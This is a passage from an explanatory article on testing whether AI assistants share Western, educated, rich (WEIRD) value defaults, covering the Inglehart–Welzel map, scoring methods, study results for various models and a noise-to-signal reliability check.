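# WEIRD defaults in Western AI assistants: how to test for a shared cultural bias and correct it

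## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants are conversational programs built on large language models, which companies train on large collections of text to predict what comes next. People in most countries use them, and American companies build the best-known ones. Critics argue that these assistants, whoever makes them, start from the same assumptions about values, persons and knowledge, and that these assumptions are typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. This argument combines several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

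The anthropologist Gareth Barkin gives an example of what the critics mean in The Jakarta Post. A friend of his asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. It left out consensus and family harmony, which tend to matter more in Indonesian social life.

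The story is second-hand and concerns a single chat. It doesn't show what Claude would have answered, or what ChatGPT would have answered an hour later, and some Indonesians might welcome the advice. But the reply assumes, without saying so, that a person is an individual with his own preferences and that a family is a set of relationships he may keep or end. This is an epistemic assumption, meaning an unstated premise about what counts as knowledge, evidence, a good reason, or a basic category such as "person" or "family". It is harder to notice than an opinion because the reply never presents it as something to agree or disagree with.

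### Where the label comes from

The term WEIRD comes from a criticism of psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) asked how far psychologists can generalise from the people they study. An earlier count had found that 96% of subjects in leading journals came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Henrich and colleagues reviewed the comparative experiments then available and found that Westerners were near one end of the human range on many measures, so findings from such a narrow sample may not hold for people elsewhere.

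Two of those measures, self-concept and reasoning style, are relevant to the family dispute. When people complete sentences that begin "I am", Australians, Americans, Canadians and Swedes tend to list traits and attitudes, while Malaysians, East Asians, Maasai and Cook Islanders are more likely to mention roles and relationships. Westerners also lean towards analytic reasoning, which considers a thing apart from its setting and applies rules based on its category. Most other populations in the review lean towards holistic reasoning, which explains a thing by its relations to its surroundings. Advice that treats a family quarrel as one man's preferences against other people's demands somewhat resembles the Western pattern on both measures.

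Henrich and colleagues claimed less than the label "WEIRD" now suggests. By "Western" they meant north-western Europe and societies of British descent such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and they conceded that the word has problems. They intended no moral judgement by the acronym, took no position on why populations differ, and expected a full accounting to show that humans have a great deal in common. Their own evidence also doesn't divide neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD groups. In one cooperation game, Chinese students behaved much like students in Zurich, and American undergraduates differ from other American adults on many measures. The review doesn't describe a single "non-WEIRD" culture either, since populations outside the label also differ from one another.

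For anybody testing an assistant, it matters more that the review deliberately left out personal values. Researchers already expect values to vary, and the review was about effects that psychologists had assumed were universal. Calling an assistant's *values* WEIRD therefore extends the term from experimental psychology to opinion surveys. The extension is reasonable, but a finding in one domain does not automatically apply to the other. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, also questioned the experiments themselves. They suggested that results in economic games may vary because people interpret the situation differently, not because of deep psychological differences. The same doubt applies to a language model's answer to a survey question, where it is even less clear how the model interprets the question.

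### The survey and the map

The standard instrument for measuring values is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has repeated its questions across many countries since the early 1980s. Its samples represent all adults living in private households in each country, and interviewers collect most answers face to face, as Atari, Xue and colleagues explain in *Which Humans?* (2023), a paper that put the survey's questions to a language model. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of the survey into a two-axis chart, now called the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each country is one point on the map, calculated from its people's average answers on ten indicators.

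The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A typical question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and high scores move a country down towards the traditional end. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A typical question asks whether most people can be trusted or one has to be very careful in dealing with people, and more trust moves a country towards the self-expression end. The full list of items, set out by axis in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), also includes happiness, signing petitions, and whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified.

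According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the vertical axis reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the horizontal axis reflects how far individuals plan their lives free of obligations to kin. The Indonesian's question to ChatGPT is close to a horizontal-axis question put in everyday terms.

The map is not neutral, because the survey's own association describes the drift of populations towards the upper right, where secular and self-expressive values meet, as an "emancipatory moral progression". A critic of WEIRD defaults could see bias in an assistant's position in that corner, while the makers of the map see progress in the same position. The association also ties the drift to prosperity, education and longer lives. An assistant's position there may therefore reflect the "rich" and "educated" in the acronym as much as the "Western",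 and the map alone cannot separate them. The map also has no axis for epistemic assumptions, so two assistants could give identical answers about God and trust and still mean different things by "family".

### What counts as a default

To say what an assistant's default is, one has to know roughly how companies make an assistant.

Engineers first collect a very large amount of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes more probable next time. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026), citing OpenAI's own paper, reports that the collection for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 contained about 499 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. This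 stage produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever voice the text so far suggests. Given the opening of an Indonesian sermon, it will probably produce more of the sermon, and given a complaint on an American forum, it may well produce the replies. The base model has tendencies, but it has not yet been trained to advise users.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The company trains the model further on example answers written in the manner it wants. Then it collects preference data, records of which of several candidate answers people liked better, and adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Some companies also write down principles and train the model to answer in accordance with them. Culture can enter at each of these points, through the people who write the examples, the people who rate the answers, and the guidelines they follow.

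The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the company, or a business building on the model, places before the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. It can set a tone or a role, or state that the customers live in Jakarta.

A default is what an assistant answers when the user names no culture, country or viewpoint. All the stages contribute to it, so a tester who queries the bare model through a developer's interface may get different answers from those a user gets in the company's app, and needs to record which one was tested. Language is a borderline case. The Indonesian's question drew a default answer under this definition, because he wrote in Indonesian but named no country. Much of the dispute is about whether an assistant *ought* to treat the language of a question as a hint about the person asking, which this definition doesn't settle.

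Abiri and Towfigh go further and argue that the later stages adjust a model's output without restructuring its foundation. They say the text stage makes one way of knowing the default and every other a deviation. They infer this from how the techniques work and do not measure it. The "majority" whose way of knowing they describe is a majority of published text, much of which comes from countries with an eighth of the world's people. If they are right, base models should already show the defaults that assistants show, which researchers can check.

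Two other things are easy to mistake for a default, and one is what a model knows about a culture. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) had models estimate how people in a given country had answered the survey in a given round. A model could do this perfectly for Pakistan and still give a Dutch-sounding answer when nobody mentions Pakistan. Barkin found the same gap with *malu*, an Indonesian word for a kind of shared social awareness. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini included its social side when he asked for a definition, but treated it as a private feeling of shame when a question merely used the word.

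The other is the range of things a model will say on request, such as when a user asks it to answer as a Nigerian grandmother. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) plots the two separately. One chart shows the position of an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, without any persona, and another shows the positions of the many personas generated with it. A wide spread on the second chart is not evidence that the point on the first is balanced, but it does suggest that users who think to ask for a correction may be able to get one. Barkin's friend noticed the mismatch, but Barkin suspects that many users would not.

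### How the argument developed

Two lines of criticism, with little to do with each other at first, fed into the present claim.

The first concerned data. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that a large dataset is not necessarily diverse, because the range of people represented narrows at three points. First, internet users are disproportionately young and from developed countries. Second, collectors sample only particular parts of the internet. For example, OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Third, filters remove some of the collected text. One widely used collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, which also removes pages from online communities of gay and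 transgender people. They argued that at each step, the people most likely to hold "hegemonic" views, those of the dominant groups, are also the most likely to remain in the data.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, warns that web text overrepresents hegemonic views, including white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist ones. This is only partly an early statement of the WEIRD thesis, though later critics often treat it as one. It supports the general idea that models inherit a slanted sample, but it does not predict the particular slant that value surveys are used to detect. A model that simply reproduced those hegemonic views would land some way from the tolerant, self-expressive corner of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Something else, perhaps post-training, would have to account for the difference.

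The second line of research came from economics and computer science and did not concern values or language models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. This was already often compared to planting a field with one crop, which a single pathogen can destroy. They showed that sharing an algorithm can cause harm even without a comparable outside shock.

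Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants with its own human evaluator or uses a more accurate ranking from a single vendor. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. If both use the vendor, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, without an independent evaluation of the remaining applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, using the vendor can be the better option for each firm whatever the other does, even though the two hires together are worth less than if both firms had kept their human evaluators.

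The proof starts from the fact that, at equal accuracy, a firm choosing second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. Suppose the algorithm's accuracy rises until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own human evaluator. Two firms using the algorithm then each earn, on average, what a firm with a human evaluator would earn against a rival using the algorithm. That firm would earn more if its rival also used a human evaluator, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Two firms with human evaluators therefore do better than two firms using the algorithm. If the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, but they still do worse than if both used human evaluators.

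In that paper, monoculture means one shared algorithm. For assistants, the term needs a broader meaning, in which many people rely on systems that are the same *or behave alike*, so that the systems' biases and errors coincide. Two firms that buy the same ranking necessarily agree, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train separate models, so anyone who claims that these models form a monoculture has to show that they behave alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) then examined whether monoculture leads to outcome homogenization, in which the same people get the same bad result from every system they encounter.

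Atari and colleagues brought the two lines together in 2023, when they objected to calling language models "human-like" and asked which humans the models resemble. They tested only OpenAI's GPT and found that it is an outlier among human populations and closest to the WEIRD ones. They called the training data the most likely cause but did not test this. People sometimes cite the paper as evidence about other companies' models, which it is not.

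### Four claims

The critics' thesis contains four claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The claim that the defaults are WEIRD gains support if default answers are closer to those of WEIRD samples than to those of other samples on surveys, on reasoning tasks and in open-ended advice, however the tester words the question. It loses support if the answers scatter when the wording changes, or if they are closest to those of some other population. A model may also resemble no population closely, with WEIRD countries merely the least distant. A report that gives only a ranking of countries might show that a model's answers are nearest to those of the Netherlands, but not how near they are.

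Raw agreement is weak evidence for the claim that different companies' assistants share the same defaults, because any two competent assistants will both say that Jakarta is in Indonesia. A tester needs a null comparison, which is the similarity to expect if the models did not share a bias, and must then find similarity well above that level. Differences between companies about as large as those between countries would count heavily against the claim.

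The third claim, that a common origin explains the agreement, is causal, so correlations can give it only weak support. Good evidence would come from changing a suspected cause, such as the mix of languages in the training text or the people who rate the answers, and checking whether the default changes. Models with similar text but different defaults, or different text but similar defaults, would be evidence against the claim. There is some tentative evidence against its simplest version, in which the developer's country determines the default. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of translation by Chinese and American models, cites earlier work in which models clustered more by how their makers had aligned them than by the makers' nationality.

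People who accept the other three claims often take the claim of harm for granted. Harm requires that someone be worse off than under a stated alternative, such as a user who acts on advice that does not fit his family, or a society whose ways of thinking about education grow more uniform. Evidence that users recognise foreign advice and discount it would weaken the claim, as would evidence that many of them prefer it. Even in hiring, where the idea of monoculture was first worked out, the size of the harm is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a bound on the loss in one such market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

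Assistants can all be WEIRD without being alike. If one answered like a typical Swede and another like a typical American, both would be WEIRD, but they would disagree about God. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave the map's ten questions to twelve models, with a neutral instruction to answer as a human being of no particular country. Every model that answered enough questions to get a position fell in the self-expressive half of the map. Within that half, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 3.66 on the horizontal axis and 0.18 on the vertical, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and 0.39, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, scored 6.05 and −1.72. GPT-4o is therefore about 2.4 units from Claude and about 3 from GPT-4o-mini. These distances are rough, since changing the tone of the instruction moved one model by 2.4 units, but they are large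 enough that models in the same half can't be assumed to be alike.

A monoculture can also exist without being WEIRD. Barkin reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, asked about a disagreement at work, tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing to preserve harmony, while Western models recommend speaking directly in private. If every assistant gave the Chinese models' advice, the result would be a monoculture that isn't WEIRD. On the survey questions, however, the Chinese model Yi-6B was only about half a unit from GPT-4o, much closer than Claude was. These are different models and different tests, so the two findings may not conflict. A single model may well also give typically Western answers to a survey and typically Chinese advice about work.

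Of the four, harm depends least on the others. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms do worse by sharing an algorithm that has no cultural slant. If the man in Indonesia breaks with his family on bad advice, he loses them whether or not Claude and Gemini would have given him the same.

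## Placing an assistant on a map of human values

The usual evidence that an assistant's defaults are WEIRD is its position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. To find that position, a tester asks the model questions from the World Values Survey, then puts its answers through the same calculation used to place countries on the map. The calculation is simple, but the tester makes several choices that affect what the position means.

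### From survey questions to coordinates

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) worked out the procedure that Nguyen and Ahmad later followed. It started from the ten questions behind the map, but a tester can use more. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) used 55 questions from the survey, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. If all countries agree on a question, such as whether family is important, a model's answer does little to place it on the map. But a test that contains only divisive questions will probably make a model that gives firm answers look further from most countries than the whole survey would.

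Tao and colleagues told the model "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and asked for a number or a letter without reasons. They repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". Pourdavood instead asked Claude for the option that best represented its own view. Tao's prompts test how accurately a model describes people, so a model that predicted people's answers perfectly could land near the human average, whatever it would answer for itself. If it lands next to Finland, it has described the average person wrongly, but the map doesn't show whether it would also give Finnish answers when asked for its own view.

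The tester then collects several answers to each question, because a model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Tao and colleagues set it to zero, where the model nearly always picks the most probable word. Repeating a question would have added little, so they relied on the ten wordings for variation. Pourdavood set it to 1 and asked each question five times. Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer. Repeated answers from one model therefore aren't equivalent to answers from a sample of people.

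The tester must convert some answers to numbers before averaging them. "I might sign a petition", for example, becomes the middle value of three. The tester then standardizes each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human answers spread. Suppose people's answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures). A model that answers 10 would score (10 − 5) / 3, or about 1.67. Using the human average is important because subtracting the average of the models tested would always put the group in the middle of the map and hide any slant that all the models shared.

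Tao and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce ten standardized answers to two coordinates. This method finds the weighted sum of the answers on which people differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. They then rotated the two sums so that each question counts mainly towards one of them. The weights came only from 393,536 sets of human answers, so that a group of unusual models could not shift the axes. However, this means a model may differ from every human population in a way that barely affects either sum, and the map will not show it. Together the two sums account for 39% of the variation in people's answers.

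The last piece of arithmetic puts the two scores, PC1 and PC2, on the scale of the published map:

x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01

Nguyen and Ahmad's position for GPT-4o corresponds to a PC1 of about 1.81 and a PC2 of about 0.12, so x = 1.81 × 1.81 + 0.38 ≈ 3.66 and y = 1.61 × 0.12 − 0.01 ≈ 0.18. (PC1 equals its multiplier by coincidence.) Exactly average answers would score zero on both components and land at (0.38, −0.01). GPT-4o is about 3.3 units to the right of that point.

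The same formula can give different results with different inputs. Tao and colleagues computed the components from individuals' answers, scored every person, and averaged the scores by country. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged each country's answers first and computed the components from the 88 country averages, although the survey association gives the formula for individuals' scores. Country averages differ from one another less than people do, so the standard deviation is smaller and the same answer gets a more extreme score. In the invented example, a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3 would raise the model's score from 1.67 to 2.5. A unit on one study's map may therefore not equal a unit on the other's, so it is safer to compare models within one study than across the two.

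*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* breaks the ten items into thirteen component variables and weights them equally, for both survey respondents and models, instead of using the estimated weights. This makes the scoring easy to repeat, but the coordinates may not match those on the published map.

### What the ten items contribute

In this table, "right" means towards self-expression and "up" means towards secular-rational values.

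| Item | Possible answers | Main axis | Answer that moves the point right or up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 1 to 4 | Horizontal | Very happy |
| Trust in people | Most can be trusted, or one must be very careful | Horizontal | Most can be trusted |
| Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Horizontal | Have done |
| Homosexuality | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Horizontal | Always justifiable |
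| Aims for the country (post-materialist index) | Two of four goals, scored 1 to 3 | Horizontal | A say in government and free speech, over order and stable prices |
| Importance of God | 1 to 10 | Vertical | Not at all important |
| Abortion | 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always) | Vertical | Always justifiable |
| National pride | 1 to 4 | Vertical | Not at all proud |
| More respect for authority | Good, don't mind, bad | Vertical | Bad |
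| Qualities to encourage in children (autonomy index) | Up to five of eleven, scored −2 to 2 | Vertical | Independence and determination, over obedience and religious faith |

Some of these questions don't suit a language model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) observes that some of the survey's questions are much more about respondents' experience than their values. The question about happiness looks like one example, and the question about petitions looks like another, since a model has never signed one. The question about national pride is even less suitable, because the standard prompt gives the model no nationality. On these three items, the model can only predict what a person might say.

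The scales also differ in how finely they measure. The trust item has only two answers, and if they are coded one unit apart, its standard deviation is at most 0.5. A model that switches from "careful" to "can be trusted" therefore moves by at least two standard deviations on that item. On a ten-point item with a standard deviation of 3, a one-point change is a third of a standard deviation. How far the model's point on the map moves also depends on the item's weight, but a single changed answer on a two-option item can move it a long way.

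### What the early GPT studies found

In 2023, Atari and colleagues compared GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations, using the survey's seventh round instead of the ten-item map. They asked GPT each question 1,000 times to get about as many answers as a national sample. Across the 262 variables that remained after data cleaning, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

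Their best-known number is a correlation of −.70 between a nation's similarity to GPT and its cultural distance from the United States. Nations that are culturally farther from the United States tend to be less similar to GPT. They measured similarity by correlating GPT's answers with each nation's average answers, and took cultural distance from published estimates, which existed for 49 nations.

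This doesn't show that being Western is what matters. The same similarity figures correlated at .85 with income per head (on a logarithmic scale) and at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, so a nation's wealth predicts its resemblance to GPT at least as well as its cultural closeness to America does. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate the effects of the five WEIRD traits. They compared an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, with 64 countries and territories on 47 of the survey's questions, and scored each country separately on how Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic it was. With all five scores in one regression, only "Western" and "rich" predicted how close the model was to a country, and "rich" was the stronger predictor. One regression on one old model can't settle the question, particularly since rich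 countries also produce more text.

Atari and colleagues also found evidence that GPT is an outlier among *all* the human populations, though people quote it less often. As a check, they ran a principal component analysis on the survey variables. On the first two components, which covered 34.3% of the variation, GPT was near the WEIRD countries, as before. On the third and fourth, it stood apart from every nation. GPT's nearest human neighbours were WEIRD, but it differed from them too, which a two-axis chart alone would not show.

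Tao and colleagues then placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on the ten-item map with 107 countries and territories. All five were on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time. For four models, the researchers report the nearest and farthest countries and the average distance to all countries. The fifth, GPT-3, had an average distance of 2.39, but this figure comes from a single wording of the prompt because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could try the others.

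| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance to all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

These results are good evidence of how OpenAI's models up to mid-2024 answered survey questions in English. Tao and colleagues suggested several possible causes (the English prompts, the training text, the values of an American development team) but did not test which were responsible. They also warned against assuming that a model's survey answers predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

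### Twelve models from four origins

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise in 2026 with models from the United States, Europe and China, and one of joint Saudi and Chinese origin. They queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models on 6 May and the others, which anyone can download, on 7 July. They asked all the questions in English. Each position below is an average over the ten descriptions that Tao and colleagues used.

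| Model | Origin | x (self-expression) | y (secular-rational) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | US | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | US | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | US | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | US | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | US | not placed | not placed |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
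| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | not placed | not placed |

Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B have no position on the map because they refused some of the questions. All ten models with a position, including four Chinese ones, are in the self-expression half. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western bias replicates robustly.

That seems right for the horizontal axis, with some qualifications. The right half of the map includes countries outside the West, such as Uruguay, and some of the models are not far into it. Gemma2-2B is only half a unit to the right of the point where exactly average answers land. The models share no common position on the vertical axis, where they range from −1.72 to 3.96 and two of the Chinese ones are above the top edge of Nguyen and Ahmad's chart. The table supports the claim that all ten models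 are tolerant and trusting by world standards, but not that they all answer like north-western Europeans.

Nguyen and Ahmad also check their map against a position from Tao and colleagues' work, at 3.35 and 0.50. GPT-4o is about 0.45 units away from it, and the average of the ten models is 0.39 units away. It is unclear what they replicated, because they describe this reference both as the average of Tao and colleagues' GPT models and as GPT-4o's position. The agreement is encouraging either way, but the ten-model average is weak evidence because the models are so spread out.

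Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.28, which makes it the second least self-expressive model in the table. Yet Pourdavood scored the older Claude Sonnet 4 on the same two axes and found it more self-expressive than any of 90 countries. Anthropic may have changed the model, and the two studies used different questions. The prompts may also explain some of the gap, because Nguyen and Ahmad told Claude to answer as a human being and Pourdavood asked for its own view. If Claude estimates what people think in the first case and states a position in the second, both results could be correct. Testing one version of Claude with both prompts on the same ten questions would help determine whether the prompts matter.

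### Distance, correlation and nearest neighbour

After a model has answered, a tester still has to determine which human values its answers are closest to. The several ways of doing this can give different results.

The most direct measure is distance on the map, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), either to one country or averaged over all of them. The average measures how badly a model fits the world's countries overall, but it counts Andorra as heavily as any large country. It would also be large for a model that matched Sweden perfectly, because Sweden is far from most countries. GPT-3.5-turbo is close to this case. It is only 0.24 units from Sweden and has the largest average distance of Tao and colleagues' models. GPT-4 has a smaller average distance, but no country is within 0.8 units of it. Which of the two is more biased depends on whether bias means resembling one culture or being far from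 most cultures.

Distances on the map also miss any differences that the map leaves out. A model whose answers express trust in strangers but rule out signing a petition can land on the same spot as one with the opposite answers, because both items count toward the same axis. The tester can avoid this by measuring distance over all the original items, as Atari and colleagues did with their 262 variables, but a flat map can't show those distances accurately.

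The second way is to correlate the model's answers with each country's average answers. Correlation measures whether the two rise and fall together across questions, but not how extreme they are. If a country averages 6, 7 and 8 on three questions and a model answers 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model is four points off on the first question and two on the last. Mixed scales can also inflate the correlation. If some items run from 1 to 2 and others from 1 to 10, nearly everyone gives higher numbers on the second kind, so a tester who doesn't standardize the answers will find the model positively correlated with almost every country.

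Pourdavood's results show that a model's answers can correlate strongly with a country's and still be more extreme than any country's average. Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at .86 with Germany, its best match, at .77 with the United States, which came 14th, and at .28 with Libya, which came last of 89. But on 31 of the 47 questions with repeated answers, Claude was outside the range of all 90 country averages. It gave homosexuality 10 out of 10, where the highest country average was 9.02, and an item on income equality 2 out of 10, where the lowest was 4.37.

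Pourdavood calls this extending "beyond all human populations". The finding is real, but it is less unusual than it sounds. A country's average can reach 10 only if everyone surveyed answers 10, which happens in no country, though many individuals do answer 10. The comparison is between one respondent who gives nearly the same answer every time and averages that mix liberal and conservative citizens. A firmly liberal Dane would probably also fall outside the range of country averages on many of these questions. The comparison does show that Claude answers like a person with strong and consistent views, and not like the average of any country.

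Qi and colleagues instead compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting between options needed to turn one distribution into the other. It distinguishes a model that is certain of 10 from a divided country, even if the country's average is high. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and it worked poorly on newer models. Qi and colleagues chose an old model because models such as GPT-4 tended to give nearly all the probability to one answer and refused more often.

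The third way, naming the nearest country, is the easiest to understand but also the easiest to misuse, because some country is always nearest, however far away it is. Which country that is depends on the method and on the list of candidates. For the same answers from Claude, Pourdavood found Germany nearest by correlation, Denmark nearest on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, and New Zealand nearest on a chart that compresses all the questions into two dimensions. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026) compares eight models with eight benchmark countries, so the nearest country can only be one of those eight. Nguyen and Ahmad required complete data, which left them with 88 countries where Tao and colleagues had 107. They say the gap is mainly due to several European countries with missing items. Earlier models landed in that part of the map, so some of the most likely nearest neighbours may be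 absent.

These variations don't matter much for a claim about WEIRD defaults, because Germany, Denmark and New Zealand are all WEIRD, but they do matter for any claim that an assistant is "Danish". Anybody who reports a nearest country should also give the distance to it and, for comparison, the distance from that country to its own nearest neighbour.

### Which current assistants have a position

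A new user in October 2026 would encounter few of the models on these maps. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Nine of Nguyen and Ahmad's twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the models that usually run leading assistants. The most recent Claude with published coordinates is Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's middle tier. The Economist placed 25 models in July 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a version of Grok, according to a summary by the investor Tomasz Tunguz.

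All these tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the companies released or announced in September 2026, so they don't show where any of the three falls on the map. An older model's position may not apply to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo was a quarter of a unit from Sweden, but its GPT-4 was nearly a unit from the nearest country. Testing a new model takes only a hundred short queries, with ten questions each asked in ten wordings.

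## Checking whether the map reading is reliable

A hundred queries are enough to place a model on the map, but another hundred with slightly different wording may place it somewhere else. Before interpreting the position, a tester needs to know how much it depends on how the questions were asked.

### What goes into one answer

Suppose a tester asks a model how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, and it answers 8. That answer depends partly on chance, since the model might have answered 7 a minute later, and partly on the wording. *Measuring the Machine* tried 6 to 20 paraphrases of each survey question and found that models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalized. The models also chose "somewhat important" more readily than "moderately important". The tester wants to measure what remains, which is the model's stable tendency.

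The tester can send the same prompt many times to see how much of the result is due to chance. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. A zero temperature also hides how likely the model was to give a different answer. A model that has a 60% chance of answering that most people can be trusted at a higher temperature will give that answer nearly every time at zero.

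A stable tendency may not be a value, either. Didenko and colleagues summarise work by Meyer and colleagues on 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires, many of which include opposed statements. Someone who agrees that she is talkative should disagree that she is quiet, and people's scores on opposed statements were strongly negatively correlated (−.69 to −.82). The models' scores were positively correlated (+.61 to +.81), so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. This habit would appear in every rerun, and a tester who checked only for stability would mistake it for an opinion. The map guards against this slightly, because a high number moves a model up on the abortion question and down on the question about God.

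### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad turned the comparison of noise and tendency into a single number, the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR), which they calculated for each model on each question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

All three terms are standard deviations.

- σ_seed measures chance. It is the spread of a model's answers over ten reruns of one prompt, each with a different seed, the number that starts the random draws.
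- σ_prompt measures wording. It is the spread over 30 versions of the instruction, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent with a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone.
- σ_culture is the supposed signal. It is the spread between the average answers of the twelve models.

If a model has a σ_seed of 0.3 and a σ_prompt of 0.9 on a question where σ_culture is 1.0, its NSR is 1.2. Anything above 1.0 fails, because the noise is larger than the differences between models that the question is supposed to detect.

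The result depends on how one adds up the noise. If chance and wording act independently, their variances add, not their standard deviations, so the combined noise is √(0.3² + 0.9²), or about 0.95, and the same model passes. Nguyen and Ahmad knew this and chose the plain sum as an upper bound on the noise, which they say gives a score above 1.0 a strict meaning. This seems backwards, because overestimating the noise makes a pass more convincing and a failure less so.

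Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no score because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 failed by scoring above 1.0, and 14 of those scored above 2.0. Recalculating the scores from the published table with the root of the summed squares, a more lenient method, still leaves about 37 failures, roughly a third of the pairs. AceGPT-7B had the worst score, 5.56 on abortion, based on only five usable reruns and nine usable wordings.

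GPT-4o failed on six questions out of ten, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two and Qwen2.5-3B on none. The two steadier models also have the most extreme positions in the coordinate table, one far to the right and the other above the top of the chart. Steady answers evidently don't make a position plausible, and Nguyen and Ahmad call the ratio a check on reliability, not validity.

Some of the formula's inputs have weaknesses. Claude's σ_seed is zero on every question because Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set a seed, so the zero isn't evidence that its answers are stable. When Pourdavood repeated the questions, an older Claude model did change some of its answers. For the OpenAI models, the rewording runs used the default temperature, so σ_prompt already includes some random variation, which the formula counts twice. All 30 rewordings changed only the instruction and not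 the survey question, so σ_prompt doesn't measure sensitivity to the question's wording or the order of the options.

### What a high ratio does and doesn't undermine

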